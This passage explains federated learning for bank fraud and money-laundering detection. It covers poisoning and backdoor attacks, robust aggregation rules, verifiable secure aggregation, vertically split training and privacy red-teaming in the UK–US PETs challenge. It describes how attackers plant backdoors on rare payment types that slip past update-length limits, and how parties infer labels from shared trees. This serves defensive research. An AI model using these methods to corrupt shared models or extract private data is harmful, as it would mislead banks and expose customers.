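A bank can damage a shared model without meaning to. Suppose its database codes fraud as 0 and legitimate payments as 1, the reverse of what the consortium agreed. Even if the bank runs the training program correctly, its update will train the model to approve frauds. A saboteur who swapped the labels on purpose would send the same update. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can tell deliberate corruption from accidental failure by looking at the updates, so the same defences have to deal with both.

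A single wrong label has the same effect on a small scale. If a bank marks a fraudulent payment as legitimate, the error signal changes sign, so training lowers the fraud scores of similar payments instead of raising them.

Deliberate attacks take two forms. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training records, and the participant's software then computes an update from them as usual. Even a bank's customers could do this, through the payments they make. In model poisoning, an attacker controls the software and can send any update. Model poisoning can do more damage, because the attacker can send updates that no set of records could produce.

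Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Others want a backdoor, which makes the model wrong only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. In a fraud model, the feature might be a certain merchant code combined with a certain range of amounts. The model would pass each bank's usual tests, because the bank's past payments include few or no cases with that feature.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) expect the coordinator to notice general damage eventually, because the model's accuracy stops improving. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less confident that small losses would be noticed, since an operator whose model is right 80% of the time cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. A bank can compare the shared model with one it trains alone. That would show whether the shared model had become useless, but not whether it had lost half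 its advantage over the bank's own.

### Why banks are exposed

Fraud labels arrive late. JAM's researchers put the delay at about two months for card payments, so a bank that trains on last month's payments has many undiscovered frauds marked as legitimate. If 100 frauds took place and customers have reported 40, the model learns from the other 60 to let such payments through. The newest types of fraud are probably over-represented among those 60. Money-laundering labels are even less reliable because they are mostly the banks' own suspicions.

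Insiders could also corrupt a bank's contribution. An employee bribed by criminals could wrongly close alerts as false alarms, and those decisions would become training labels. An engineer at the company that maintains the training software could do more harm, perhaps at every member bank at once.

A shared model also gives every bank the same weaknesses. A thief who finds a type of payment that the model misses can use it at all of them, whereas if each bank trained its own model, the thief would have to start again at the next bank. Banks can limit this risk by running their own models alongside the shared one. Training the shared model further on local records is less reliable, since Shejwalkar and colleagues note that such personalisation cannot fix a badly corrupted model.

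Most research on poisoning assumes that attackers control 20% to 50% of the participants. This is far-fetched for phones, because an attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of the users of Google's keyboard app. In a consortium of five banks, however, one compromised member is 20% of the participants.

### Combining updates so that none can dominate

Federated averaging does not limit how much one participant can change the average. Suppose five banks with the same number of records send updates of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and −10 for one of the model's weights. The mean is −1.16, so the weight moves in the wrong direction even though four of the five banks agreed on the right one.

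Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far:

- The median is the middle value, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without −10 and 1.2, the average is 1.0.
- Krum, which dates from 2017, picks the update that lies closest to its neighbours. With $n$ participants of whom $q$ may be bad, it adds up each update's squared distances to the $n - q - 2$ nearest others and keeps the update with the lowest total. Here that means two neighbours. The totals are 0.02 for both 1.0 and 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, and about 240 for −10, so Krum picks 1.0 or 1.1.
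- Norm bounding shrinks any update that is longer than an agreed limit and then takes the mean. With a limit of 1.5, the −10 becomes −1.5 and the mean is 0.54.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so the result may combine values from different banks. Krum keeps one bank's whole update and discards all the others, which can sharply reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that, on an image task with 1,000 participants and no attackers, accuracy was 86.6% for plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's method, reached 86.2%.

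In their basic form, the median and Krum also ignore how many records each bank has. A bank therefore cannot gain influence by reporting a false record count, but a bank with ten million customers has no more influence than one with ten thousand.

### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose the fifth bank sends 3.0 instead of −10, and 3.0 is its true value. A new type of fraud that no other bank has seen yet has appeared among its customers.

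| Rule | Fifth update is a false −10 | Fifth update is an honest 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.16 | 1.44 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Norm bounding at 1.5 | 0.54 | 1.14 |

The median is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the fifth bank had sent 1.3 or 300. Using the median discards what that bank knows, which is what the others joined the consortium to learn. Norm bounding keeps a little of that information but also lets through more of the false update.

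*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this loss with 20 honest participants who trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the participants held different ones. Averaging reached an accuracy of 98.75%, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The robust rules had learned the most common digits and ignored the rest, a failure that would make a fraud model useless because fraud is rare. When the participants had similar data, every rule scored above 97%.

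Their remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the updates themselves. With groups of two, the median rose to 95.59% and Krum to 93.27%. But one bad update spoils its whole group, so one bad bank in five becomes one bad group in three. Bucketing would not help the bank with the new fraud type either. Whichever bank it is paired with, its group has the highest average of the three, so the median excludes it.

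Attackers can exploit differences between participants without sending anything unusual. In another test, five of 25 participants copied an honest one, which gave that participant's data too much weight. No filter could remove the copies, because they were identical to a genuine update. Averaging reached 92.73%, but the median fell to 64.27% and Krum to 37.33%. The best robust rule, centred clipping, scored 91.53%. It limits how far each update may lie from an estimate of the average, and it matched averaging when there were no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it, although someone has to choose the limit.

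Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, suggested grouping participants with similar data, then aggregating robustly within each group. This suits a system with thousands of phones, but in a consortium of five banks, the one with the new fraud type would be alone in its group, and nobody could check its update.

### The error that no rule removes

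Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable, because the coordinator cannot tell whether a participant whose update looks odd is malicious or has valuable data that nobody else has.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how large the problem is. Let $f$ of the $n$ participants be bad, let $\nabla L_i$ be the gradient of honest participant $i$, and let $\nabla L$ be the average over the honest participants. Two numbers, $G$ and $B$, describe how much the honest participants differ:

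$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \text{ honest}} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

$G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best joint model, where $\nabla L$ is zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that model. No method can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then, in the worst case, the model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least

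$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

where $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

If $B$ is zero, the first condition gives the classical limit that fewer than half of the participants can be bad, so five banks can tolerate two bad members. If $B$ is 1, the limit falls to a third, and they can tolerate only one. If $B^2$ is 3, the limit is a fifth, and they can tolerate none. The error grows with $B$ even while the number of bad banks is within the limit. With one bad bank out of five, the second fraction is 1/3 when $B$ is zero, 1/2 when $B$ is 1, and 1 when $B^2$ is 2.

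The proof compares two situations. In both, some banks' data favour one model, some favour another, and the rest fall in between. The banks at one extreme are lying in the first situation, and those at the other extreme are lying in the second. Because the coordinator receives the same messages either way, any method must produce the same model, which is wrong in at least one of the situations. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that, for standard training methods, the known formula for the error is exact up to a constant, however closely the aggregation rule follows the honest average.

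Longer training does not reduce this error, which disappears only if a single model suits every honest participant perfectly, making $G$ zero. Karimireddy and colleagues expect this to be roughly true of very large neural networks. It is unlikely for a logistic regression that has a few dozen weights and is trained on labels that are inconsistent across banks.

These are worst-case results, and real liars may do less harm. But a bank cannot avoid them by choosing a better formula. It needs evidence from outside the updates, such as a phone call in which the fifth bank's fraud team describes the new scheme. Banks in a consortium can get this evidence because they know who the other members are, unlike participants in a network of anonymous phones.

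### Checking updates that the coordinator cannot see

All these rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the first example, the coordinator would learn only that the five updates add up to −5.8. It might suspect a problem, but it could not find the bank responsible or remove its contribution.

The banks could compute the median or Krum with general MPC, but this takes a lot of computation because both rules need many comparisons of hidden numbers. Most designs therefore use a simpler check. *OPA* (2024) describes the typical one, in which each participant proves that its hidden update is no longer than an agreed limit. This is norm bounding, except that the participant shrinks its own update.

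The proof relies on commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides a number, and the sender cannot change the number later. In a common type, a bank commits to the number $m$ by publishing

$$c = mP + rQ$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is a random number that the bank keeps secret. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so the coordinator can connect the sealed updates to their total. RoFL builds on this:

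1. Each bank shrinks its update to the agreed limit and commits to it.
2. It sends the masked update, as in ordinary secure aggregation.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers lie within the limit.
4. The coordinator checks the proofs and rejects any update without a valid one.

The bank that wanted to send −10 cannot produce a proof for a limit of 1.5. It can still send −1.5.

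ACORN-detect, a later protocol, also requires each participant to prove that it added its mask correctly. The participants and the coordinator then check together that the masks removed from the total are the ones the participants committed to. In EIFFeL, participants hold secret shares of one another's updates, use them to run any check the group has agreed on, and leave out the updates that fail.

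The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the model. According to *Armadillo* (2025), each participant in ACORN-detect computes two commitments to lists of numbers as long as the model, one for its update and one for its mask. The size of RoFL's proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of values checked, but the work of producing them grows with the number of weights. A credit model with about 4,500 weights, like the one described earlier, should therefore need much less computation than the image models for which researchers designed these systems.

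Checking contributions takes fewer resources if banks are willing to send less information. In one version of *OPA*, a participant sends only a 0 or a 1 for each weight and proves that it has sent nothing else. If 1 means "raise this weight", a dishonest bank can change each count by at most one vote. But the votes don't include the size of the change. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison of rules, majority voting on directions reached an accuracy of 35.1%, compared with 86.6% for averaging.

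### What a length limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested whether limiting the length of updates prevents backdoors in image models. Without a limit, an attacker who controlled one of the 30 participants in a single round could plant a backdoor by magnifying that participant's update. A limit prevented this. It also stopped attackers who took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy, if the backdoor concerned common inputs, such as ordinary handwritten sevens.

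Limits on update length did much less against backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. A model learns rare cases from very few examples, so few honest updates counteract the attacker's, which does not need to be large to succeed. Most types of fraud are rare cases. If the result carries over from images to payments, length limits will protect a fraud model least in the cases it is built to detect.

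A proof of an update's length also does not show where its values came from. Proving that a bank computed the update from particular records with the agreed program is much harder.

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, give up secrecy towards the coordinator in order to filter the updates properly. The coordinator sees every update, excludes those that point in an unusual direction and proves to everyone else that it followed the agreed rule. It measures direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites:

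$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

The proofs do not show the members which updates the coordinator excluded, or how many. This also gives an attacker less feedback about how close it can get to the threshold. In tests against several kinds of poisoning, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes. At five minutes per round, 1,000 rounds would take three and a half days, which a consortium that retrains monthly could accept.

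Like the median, the filter can discard an honest update because it differs from the rest. Suppose four banks each send the update (1, 0) for two weights, and a fifth, which has seen a new fraud type, sends (0, 1). The sum is (4, 1). Each of the four matching updates has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the sum, and the fifth has 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the bank that has seen the new fraud type.

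### Privacy, robustness and accuracy together

Banks can also protect their records by adding noise before they send their updates, in which case the coordinator can inspect each noisy update and apply a robust rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved what this costs. They assume a curious coordinator, on the grounds that banks and hospitals may not be able to trust one with their data. Each of $n$ participants has $m$ records, up to $f$ participants are bad, the model has $d$ weights and $\varepsilon$ sets the strictness of differential privacy. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case error is at least

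$$\frac{d}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f\,G^2}{n}$$

The first term is the error that privacy alone adds, and the last is the error that robustness adds when the honest participants' data differ. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both. The noise added for privacy makes honest updates differ more from one another, so false ones are harder to detect.

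The middle term is small for a bank's model. The first term, the error due to privacy alone, is $d/f$ times as large, or 4,500 times with 4,500 weights and one bad bank. Ten times as many records would reduce both terms by a factor of 100. The last term does not shrink with more records, so for banks with plenty of data, the differences between them are the problem that remains. Allouah and colleagues also designed a training method that comes close to the minimum error. With the ordinary median, the middle term would be up to $d$ times as large.

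The conflict between privacy and robustness would ease if the banks trusted the coordinator with their exact updates. Other researchers have shown that the two can then support each other, because a method that limits the influence of any one record also limits the influence of a false one.

### How likely attacks are

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger. They simulated data poisoning across 50 institutions, such as banks, where a small share of the customers supplied false data. The poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging, whether the false data were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. They did not test model poisoning by an institution, which they consider impractical. An attacker would have to break into a bank and stay there throughout training, and a bank that cheated would risk losing its contract and possibly being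 prosecuted.

This is reassuring about outside hackers and dishonest customers, but less so about the other risks. An insider does not need to break in, and a bank that mislabels its data by mistake breaks no law. That bank would contribute a fifth of the average in a group of five, compared with a fiftieth in a group of 50. The tests also measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor hardly changes.

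In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor attacks in a simulation of 100 participants with uneven data and unreliable connections. The coordinator picked about ten participants at random for each round. Several attacks that had seemed almost unstoppable in idealised tests became erratic, especially on tables of records, the kind of data banks have. One succeeded on shopping data but ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Others still worked well on images and text, and one remained consistently effective on one of the two tables of records.

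Part of this protection comes from random selection. A participant with a 10% chance of being selected in each round has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. Banks in a small consortium normally take part in every round, so a malicious one can attack in any round.

Few operators have adopted the defences. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, of which three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. WeBank's FATE is not one of the three.

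Experiments with financial data are scarce. Kennedy and colleagues found that earlier surveys had not related such attacks to finance, for example to the manipulation of a shared loan-approval model. In *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, Panth and Nigam (2026) divided 284,807 real card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, among ten simulated banks. The shared model caught 91.2% of frauds, compared with an average of 68% for models the banks trained alone. They do not report precision, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

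In one design, secure aggregation hides the banks' updates, and each bank attaches an integrity tag to its own. To compute the tag, the bank multiplies each number in its masked update by the corresponding number in a random list announced by the coordinator, then adds the results. Ignoring the masks, an update of (2, 3) and random numbers of (5, 7) give a tag of 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. In a simulated attack, a malformed update permanently damaged an unprotected model, while the tags allowed the coordinator to reject it.

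The tags catch only updates that do not match them. A bank that sent (200, 300) instead of (2, 3) could attach 3,100, the correct tag for (200, 300), and the coordinator would accept the update. Panth and Nigam acknowledge that a harmful update with a matching tag gets through, and suggest applying robust aggregation to the decrypted total. But the total has only one number for each weight, so there is nothing to compare it with. Their masks cancel within groups of five banks, so the coordinator could keep the groups separate, but it would still have only two totals and could not tell which was wrong if they differed.

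## Payments whose records are split between banks, from 2019

Federated averaging works only if every participant can train the whole model on its own records. A lender can do this, because it knows both the facts about its borrowers and whether they repaid. When money moves between two banks, the relevant facts are split among several institutions. Suppose a company pays €48,000 to a new supplier. The sender's bank knows that the company rarely pays anyone more than €5,000, and the receiver's bank knows that the supplier's account is nine days old. The payment network that carried the payment message may later learn that the invoice was false, but it doesn't have either bank's information.

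When two banks each hold part of a payment's record, averaging cannot combine their models. One model would have a weight for the sender's usual payments and the other a weight for the age of the receiver's account, so averaging the two weights would be meaningless. Neither bank could train its model alone anyway, because the payment network holds the label.

Payment data is split vertically, because different parties hold different fields about the same payment, and also horizontally, because the accounts are divided among many banks. *Fed-RD* (Khan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that the parties cannot simply match their records one to one, because each payment belongs to two accounts and each account may have many payments.

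### Growing a decision tree on two parties' fields

The simpler case is a purely vertical split, such as between a lender that knows who defaulted and a retailer that knows what the same people buy. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) showed how the two could together train boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. WeBank's FATE software includes the method.

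For each borrower $i$, the current model gives a probability of default $p_i$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The lender needs two numbers: the gradient $g_i = p_i - y_i$, and $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Training then works as follows:

1. The parties find their shared customers by private set intersection.
2. The lender encrypts every $g_i$ and $h_i$ and sends them to the retailer. Without encryption, the sign of $g_i$ would show who had defaulted.
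3. The retailer divides the customers into ranges of each of its fields, adds up the encrypted numbers in each range and returns the sums.
4. The lender decrypts the sums and calculates how well each possible threshold, on its own fields or the retailer's, separates defaulters from the rest.
5. If the best threshold is the retailer's, the lender tells it which one won. The retailer stores the threshold and reports which customers fall on each side.
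6. The parties repeat this on each side until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over a group of customers, and let $Q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$. If $L$ and $R$ mark the two sides of a split, the score in step 4 is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left(Q_L + Q_R - Q\right) - \gamma$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ discourage needless splits. Suppose there are six borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and the model starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. Each defaulter has a $g$ of −0.5, everyone else has 0.5, and every $h$ is 0.25. Both defaulters and one other borrower have been the retailer's customers for under a year. For these three, $G_L$ is −0.5 and $H_L$ is 0.75. For the other three, $G_R$ is 1.5 and $H_R$ is 0.75. With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ at zero, the gain is ½ × (0.33 + 3 − 0.67) = 1.33. A split that put one defaulter on each side would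 gain nothing.

The formula needs only sums, and adding encrypted numbers gives exact sums, so the parties grow the same tree they would have grown from pooled data. Cheng and colleagues call this lossless. The resulting model can still be poor. On one of their two public credit datasets, accuracy was 93% but the F1 score was only 0.26.

Neither party has a complete model. To assess a new borrower, the lender follows the tree from the top and asks the retailer for a decision at each of the retailer's branching points. If the retailer left the partnership, the lender would have to train a new model.

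### What the two parties learn about each other

The lender learns which customers fall on each side of the retailer's thresholds, and it sees the sums for every candidate split, not only the chosen one. Cheng and colleagues note that MPC could hide the sums for the rejected splits but would make training much slower.

The retailer can learn about defaults from the finished groups. Each final group, or leaf, has a value of $-G/H$, which is 0.67 for the three newer customers. In the first tree, anyone who knows that value and the starting probability can work out the share of defaulters: 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.67, or two out of three. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the leaf values with the lender, which also builds the first tree from only its own fields. Later trees fit only what the first one got wrong, so their groups reveal less about who defaulted. Building the first tree this way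 hardly changed F1, from 0.258 to 0.255 on one dataset and from 0.463 to 0.465 on the other.

Some leakage remains, because the retailer still knows which customers often land in the same leaf. *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this. The retailer counts how often each pair of customers shares a leaf, groups those who often do, and uses one known label in each group to guess the rest. On a small artificial dataset, having the label holder build ten trees alone before joint training reduced the risk of leakage by 25.1% and the model's performance by 1.6%. As another defence, the label holder can finish a branch alone once nearly everyone in it has the same label.

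Encryption also slows training. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests with a 512-bit key, which is too short to be secure, so a real system would be slower. *SecureBoost+* (2021) describes a faster version for large datasets.

### The UK–US prize challenge

Between 2022 and 2023 the British and American governments ran a contest on the harder, mixed kind of split. According to *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, they offered $1.6 million in prizes for work on financial crime and pandemics. In the financial track, teams had to find anomalous payments in artificial data from Swift. A payment network held the payments and labels, while banks held account details, including a flag that showed whether an account was normal or had a problem, such as being frozen.

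Qi describes the American half of the challenge in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. Teams first wrote a concept paper and then submitted working software, along with a version that used pooled data and no privacy protection. Judges considered privacy, accuracy, efficiency, adaptability, ease of use and innovation. Seven teams completed the financial task, and four went on to the last phase, in which independent "red teams" with access to the code spent two and a half weeks trying to extract private data.

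The judges measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A model gives each payment a score, and the user decides how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more anomalies but usually causes more false alarms. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 1, and scoring payments at random would give about 0.001 here, because about one payment in a thousand was anomalous.

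A team from Rutgers University won the American financial track. In its design, banks extract features from their account data and send them in a protected form to the network, which trains the classifier. The team reported no significant loss of accuracy compared with training on pooled data. The runners-up computed shared features under encryption and trained with differential privacy. The third-placed team trained one feature extractor across all the banks and combined its output with the network's data, using encryption and noise. In Britain, the University of Cambridge shared first place with STARLIT, a team from the company Privitar and two universities.

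The best red team in the American contest came from ETH Zurich and included all four researchers who developed the TabLeak attack. It concentrated on the account flags and reported attacks with "near-perfect accuracy" that worked on more than one design. That figure can mislead, because most accounts are probably normal and an attacker could score well by always guessing "normal". The public summary doesn't give the accuracy of that guess for comparison. It also doesn't name the designs that failed, and Dimitrov (2023) explains in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that a non-disclosure agreement prevents the team from giving details. All the top American entries used differential privacy, so a bank should not take the use of a well-known technique as proof that a system is safe. Another red team searched specifically for mistakes in how entrants had implemented such techniques.

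### IBM's random trees

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning over Vertically and Horizontally Partitioned Data* (Kadhe, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's design, which won second prize for its concept paper but was not among the final winners. An ordinary decision tree can leak information through its shape. For example, if the account flag is at the top, the network learns that the flag is closely related to fraud. IBM's design sets the branching points at random, without using the data, so a tree's shape reveals nothing about the data. The data determine only whether each leaf predicts "normal" or "anomalous".

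Some leaves depend only on the network's own fields, so it can label them alone. Others also need a flag. One leaf might cover payments in dollars, below $500,000, from accounts with a normal flag:

1. The network lists the accounts that sent dollar payments below $500,000, with the number of normal and anomalous payments from each. It encrypts the lists and pads them to a fixed length.
2. Each bank compares the encrypted account numbers with its own normal accounts and adds up the counts that match, without being able to read them.
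3. The bank adds random noise to its encrypted totals and sends them to a coordinator, which combines the totals from all the banks.
4. Each bank checks, still under encryption, whether the normal or the anomalous payments are more numerous. It keeps the answer as the leaf's encrypted label.

To check a new payment, the network sends the encrypted account number to the bank, which returns the encrypted label of the correct leaf. Only the network can decrypt this label. The network repeats this for every tree and takes a majority vote. With one anomaly in a thousand payments, nearly every leaf would predict "normal", so the network would first have to rebalance its data.

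The network has to limit how many payments it counts per account. Without a limit, one busy account could change a total by thousands, and the noise needed to hide that account would ruin the model. With a limit of 10 payments, the noise has a scale of $10/\varepsilon$.

With 100,000 accounts on each side and 800 leaves that needed a flag, the cryptographic part of training took 16 to 18 minutes. Checking a million payments took about 53 minutes. The computer processed them in large batches, so the test doesn't show how quickly a bank could check a single payment before releasing it. Kadhe and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they publish no accuracy figures.

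### Visa's two updates

Visa's entry received a special recognition prize, and its designers did publish its accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation* (Arora, Beams and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Because the network lacks only the flag, it can calculate two model updates for each payment, one for a normal receiving account and one for an abnormal one. The receiver's bank then picks the right update by oblivious transfer, so the network does not learn which one the bank chose.

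Suppose the two updates for some weight are 3 and 7. The network subtracts a random mask of 10 from each and offers the bank −7 and −3. The account is abnormal, so the bank takes −3, but it cannot work out the update because it does not know the mask. It passes the −3 to an independent coordinator, which adds up the values for thousands of payments, adds noise and sends the network the total. The network adds back all its masks and gets the noisy sum of the correct updates. If the network and the coordinator colluded, they could read every flag.

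| Model | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Network's data only | 0.60 |
| Pooled data, no noise | 0.79 |
| Visa's design, 20 passes through the data, own simulation | 0.70 |
| Visa's design, one pass, official test with a three-hour limit | 0.49 |

In the simulation, the privacy protection removed about half of the improvement from the flags. In the official test, the joint model did worse than the network could have done alone, because slow communication left time for only one pass. The first row comes from a different type of model, so comparisons with it are approximate.

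Arora and colleagues also tested how well the network could guess the flags of accounts involved in anomalous payments if it already knew a fifth of all flags. Always guessing "normal" would be right 82% of the time. The network's guesses were right 93% of the time without noise and 86% with the noise that gave an AUPRC of 0.70. More noise reduced this to 80%, no better than always guessing "normal", but also lowered AUPRC to 0.65. None of these settings has a formal differential privacy guarantee.

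Predictions also leak flags. If the network's own model classifies a payment as harmless and the joint model does not, the receiving account is probably flagged. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the network has to see the prediction.

Khan and colleagues later got similar results on the Swift data with a different design. Each party runs its own fields through a small neural network and sends the resulting list of 64 numbers to the party with the labels, which combines the lists for the payment, the sender and the receiver. AUPRC was 0.60 without the banks' data and 0.79 to 0.80 with it. Adding noise to protect privacy lowered it to 0.70 to 0.78. At the strictest privacy setting, AUPRC was 0.73 when only the sum of the three lists was revealed and 0.70 when each list was sent separately with its own noise. Revealing only the sum also reduced the traffic needed to reach 0.70 from 2,229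 GB to 166 GB.

### Models that follow the money

These designs judge one payment at a time, with a few facts about the accounts at each end. They could still miss the cleaning firm in the first section, whose money went through Banks A, B and C and came back. Graph neural networks look for such patterns by treating accounts as points and payments as lines between them. Each account has a state, a list of numbers that the network recalculates in several layers:

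$$h_v^{(\ell)} = U\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \text{AGG}\left\{\psi\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)}, h_u^{(\ell-1)}, x_e\right)\right\}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the state of account $v$ after layer $\ell$. For each payment $e$ between $v$ and another account $u$, the function $\psi$ combines the two accounts' previous states with the payment's details $x_e$. AGG merges the results, for example by addition, and $U$ produces the new state. An account's state reflects its own payments after one layer, and also those of the accounts it exchanged payments with after two.

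To update the cleaning firm's state in the second layer, Bank A needs the state of the supplier at Bank B. That state depends partly on the supplier's payment to the consultancy at Bank C, and Bank A has no record of that payment.

Losavio and colleagues compared three ways to fill this gap. In the first, Bank A estimates the supplier's state from all the payments between the supplier and any of Bank A's customers, so Bank B sends only its usual model updates. In the second, Bank B also reveals how many payments the supplier has received and made. In the third, Bank B calculates the supplier's state from its full records and sends it again in every round of training.

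### Results on AMLworld

The researchers used HI-Small, one of the artificial datasets in AMLworld, a benchmark for detecting money laundering. They assigned its banks to 4, 8, 16 or 32 groups, or silos, and trained six types of graph model for 100 rounds of federated averaging. Even with only four silos, 65% of payments crossed from one silo to another.

The first method made the largest difference. With four silos, its median gain in F1 score over federated averaging without the cross-silo payments was 0.275. As the number of silos rose to 32, the average share of an outside account's payments that a silo could see fell from 37% to 25%. The method's F1 fell by only 0.008 with PNA models and 0.028 with TransConv models, while the F1 of models without the cross-silo payments dropped towards zero. The comparisons do not appear to include a bank that uses these payments but trains alone, so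 it is unclear how much of the gain depends on joint training.

Adding the two counts helped fairly consistently and often brought F1 up to or above that of a model trained on all the data in one place. Sending full states helped only with some models and some numbers of silos.

The best method depended on the laundering pattern, at least for TransConv, the model whose results the researchers broke down by pattern. When many accounts pay into one, each sending bank sees only its own few payments, and the counts show how many are missing. With 32 silos, the counts helped more than the full states did. When one account pays many others, its own bank already sees every payment, so neither the counts nor the full states helped much. Full states helped most with cycles like the cleaning firm's, in which the payment that closes the circle may be recorded at another bank.

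### Adding noise to counts and states

Full states were also the hardest to protect. Losavio and colleagues tested this on separate artificial tasks in which a bank saw only a tenth of the activity of 16 outside accounts. In a task that depended on finding one relevant account, exact states raised AUPRC by 0.147. With enough noise to bring $\varepsilon$ down to about 195, the model did worse than one that received no states. An $\varepsilon$ of 195 gives no protection in practice, and sending new states every round would weaken the privacy guarantee further.

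Counts held up much better under noise. In a task that depended on how many payments the accounts had, exact counts added 0.047, and counts with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 still added 0.042. At that setting, the noise shifts each count up or down by about 20 payments on average, and the accounts have at most 80. This probably did little harm because the model used 16 accounts at once, so some of the errors cancelled out. Even with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, counts still added 0.004.

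But this guarantee protects a single payment, so a customer with many payments gets less protection. The banks in the HI-Small test also released counts three times, which at 0.1 per release would add up to 0.3 per payment. The noise tests used one total per account instead of separate counts for incoming and outgoing payments, and the researchers did not add noise to the HI-Small counts.

### What artificial payments can test

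Artificial data let outsiders compare methods and attack them without exposing customers. Every laundering payment is also correctly labelled, so researchers can measure recall, which Tian and colleagues could not do with real payments from Alipay. If one method beats another on the same data because it keeps payments that the other discards, that is a good reason to expect some advantage at real banks too.

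The size of the advantage is much less certain, because it depends on how the data was designed. In the Swift training data, normal payments never went to flagged accounts, so a rule that stopped every payment to a flagged account would have raised no false alarms. Real customers do pay new accounts and accounts under review, which would make the flag less informative. Visa's team also used this quirk of the Swift data to speed up training, by asking banks only about accounts that had received anomalous payments. With real data, the network would have to ask about normal payments as well, or each request would reveal to the bank that the account had received an anomalous payment.

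Scores also vary from one simulator to another. Khan and colleagues' method reached an AUPRC above 0.90 on a second artificial dataset, but no more than 0.80 on the Swift data. A bank could not use either score to predict its results on its own payments, where many of the labels are only suspicions and launderers can change their methods once a model starts to catch them.

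## Agreements between rival banks and their legal duties, from 2019

A bank might hold back from joint training even if nobody could learn anything about its customers or business, because the shared model also helps its competitors and the bank has to pay to prepare records and labels for it. How much this matters depends on what the model predicts.

The banks' interests largely align on fraud. When Bank B stops a thief, Bank A loses no customers and may avoid the thief's next attempt. But a bank with much better detection than its neighbours may drive thieves to them, and it might want to keep that advantage.

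Credit scoring is different because lenders earn money by judging borrowers better than their rivals do. Suppose Bank A knows from its records that a certain group of self-employed people repay reliably, although they look risky on paper. It can lend to them at a good margin while other banks turn them down. A shared model would let the other banks identify these customers and compete for them.

### When lenders share what they know

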